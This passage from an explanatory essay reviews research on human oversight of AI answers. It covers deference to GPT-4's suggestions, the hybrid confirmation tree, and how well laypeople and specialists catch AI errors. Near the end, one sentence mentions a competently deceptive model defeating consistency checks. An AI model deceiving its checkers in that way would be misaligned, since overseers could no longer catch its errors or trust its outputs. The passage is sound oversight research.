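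Ten people answered the questions without AI help. Recchia and colleagues report that they were right 73% of the time, about the same as everyone else, but their individual scores varied much more. Two scored 90% and 88%, higher than any of the 106 people who had seen GPT-4's answers, while two others scored only 50% and 58%. The group is too small to show that seeing GPT-4's answers made good researchers less accurate, but the narrower spread among those who saw them is what one would expect if most people ended up agreeing with those answers.

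GPT-4's research questions were also often poor. Specialists judged that only 39% of those accompanying its wrong answers were likely to lead a non-expert towards the right answer. An AI that has misunderstood a problem may fail to suggest searches that would reveal the mistake. These suggestions also left people to do the research themselves, whereas Jain and colleagues' experiment gave them quotations to read.

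### A second person to break ties

Another way to stop AI advice from influencing people is not to show it to them. Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AI advice*, tested a procedure called the hybrid confirmation tree:

1. A person and an AI each make a yes-or-no decision without seeing the other's.
2. If they agree, that decision is final.
3. If they disagree, a second person, who hasn't seen the AI's advice either, decides.

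The result is the same as a majority vote of two people and an AI, but the second person votes only when needed. Suppose each person is right 70% of the time, the AI is right 80% of the time, and their mistakes are independent. The final decision can be right in three ways:

- The first person and the AI are both right: 0.7 × 0.8 = 56%
- The first person is right, the AI is wrong and the second person is right: 0.7 × 0.2 × 0.7 = 9.8%
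- The first person is wrong, the AI is right and the second person is right: 0.3 × 0.8 × 0.7 = 16.8%

The total is 82.6%, slightly better than the AI alone. The second person has to decide 38% of cases.

Berger and colleagues tested the procedure on ten existing datasets, with 41,809 decisions by 1,229 people. They combined every possible pair of answers given without AI and compared the results with those of people who had received AI advice.

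| Task | AI's accuracy | Gain over AI advice (percentage points) | Cases needing a second person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fake hotel reviews | 87% | 6.7 | 49% |
| Predicting rearrest | 67% | 5.8 | 38% |
| Skin cancer, first dataset | 83% | 4.7 | 35% |
| Deepfake videos | 78% | 4.6 | 42% |
| Skin cancer, second dataset | 80% | 3.3 | 33% |
| False news headlines | 52% | 3.0 | 48% |
| Colonoscopy, experienced doctors | 79% | 2.2 | 20% |
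| Opinions in book reviews | 84% | 2.2 | 22% |
| Colonoscopy, less experienced doctors | 79% | 1.1 | 25% |
| Opinions in beer reviews | 84% | 0.3 | 30% |

The tree did better on all ten datasets, though four of the differences could be due to chance. Doctors made the decisions in four of the datasets, so those results don't directly concern laypeople. The comparison also favours the tree, which used the judgement of up to two people per case, while AI advice went to only one. In real use, the second person would probably know that the first had disagreed with the AI, which might affect their decision.

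### Why the tree won, and what it missed

Berger and colleagues explain the results by looking at cases where a person and the AI disagreed. People who received the AI's advice switched to its answer 34% of the time when it was right and 20% of the time when it was wrong. They mostly kept their own answers and could barely tell good advice from bad. Treating the two rates as a catch rate and a false alarm rate gives a d′ of about 0.4, similar to the figures for lay readers in the studies by Steyvers and colleagues and Shekar and colleagues.

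The second person in the tree sided with the AI in 71% of disagreements where the AI was right and 53% where it was wrong. This gives a d′ of about 0.5, which is hardly any better. The tree seems to have done better mainly because the second person sided with the AI more often, and the AI was right in 77% of all cases.

Crowdworkers in other experiments followed AI suggestions too readily, while these people followed them too rarely. In five of the datasets, the same people had already judged the cases without AI. Many may have been reluctant to change their minds, which could explain some of the difference.

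When the AI was wrong, the tree's decisions were 12 percentage points less accurate than those of people who received its advice, and 17 points less accurate than those of people without any AI. The tree therefore makes more correct decisions overall but misses more of the AI's errors. That may be worthwhile in a clinic, but it is a poor choice for a developer who wants to find where a model fails.

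### When people can't answer the question themselves

Jain and colleagues' crowdworkers were right on two-thirds of the difficult sentences without help and could find many of the answers online. Individuals in the book-review dataset were right 88% of the time. Both groups were able enough to benefit from good evidence or a second opinion. The law, surgery and Lojban questions were harder for the people answering them, and neither questioning the AI nor researching its answers made them more accurate than the AI alone.

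The tree's weakness is easiest to calculate. From the formula above, it beats the AI alone only if each person is right often enough:

| AI's accuracy | Accuracy each person needs |
|---|---|
| 80% | More than 67% |
| 90% | More than 75% |
| 98% | More than 87.5% |

In judging whether hotel reviews were fake, people were right 51% of the time and the AI 87%. The formula gives the tree an accuracy of about 69%. When people's accuracy is this close to chance, a second person's answer is mostly another guess. In that dataset, showing people the AI's verdict and telling them how accurate it was beat the tree by six percentage points.

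The debates about unfamiliar science suggest that the usefulness of arguments depends less on what people already know. But many of the successful participants in the GPT-3.5 experiment relied on getting the chatbot to contradict itself. Recchia and colleagues point out that this won't work on a model that deceives competently or is wrong in a consistent way.

Specialists can help most by breaking ties. In five of the datasets, Berger and colleagues divided people into thirds by their accuracy without AI. People in the lowest third gained 17 points over AI advice when someone from the top third broke ties, but lost about one point when the tie-breaker was also from the lowest third. Most cases never reach the tie-breaker, so this takes little of a specialist's time.

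The specialist still sees only the cases where the layperson and the AI checker disagree. Suppose the layperson catches 30% of wrong outputs, the AI checker catches 70%, and their misses are independent. If a second, similar layperson breaks ties, the tree catches 38% of the errors, far fewer than the AI checker alone. If a specialist who catches 90% breaks them, it catches 73%. The layperson and the AI checker both approved most of the errors that remain.
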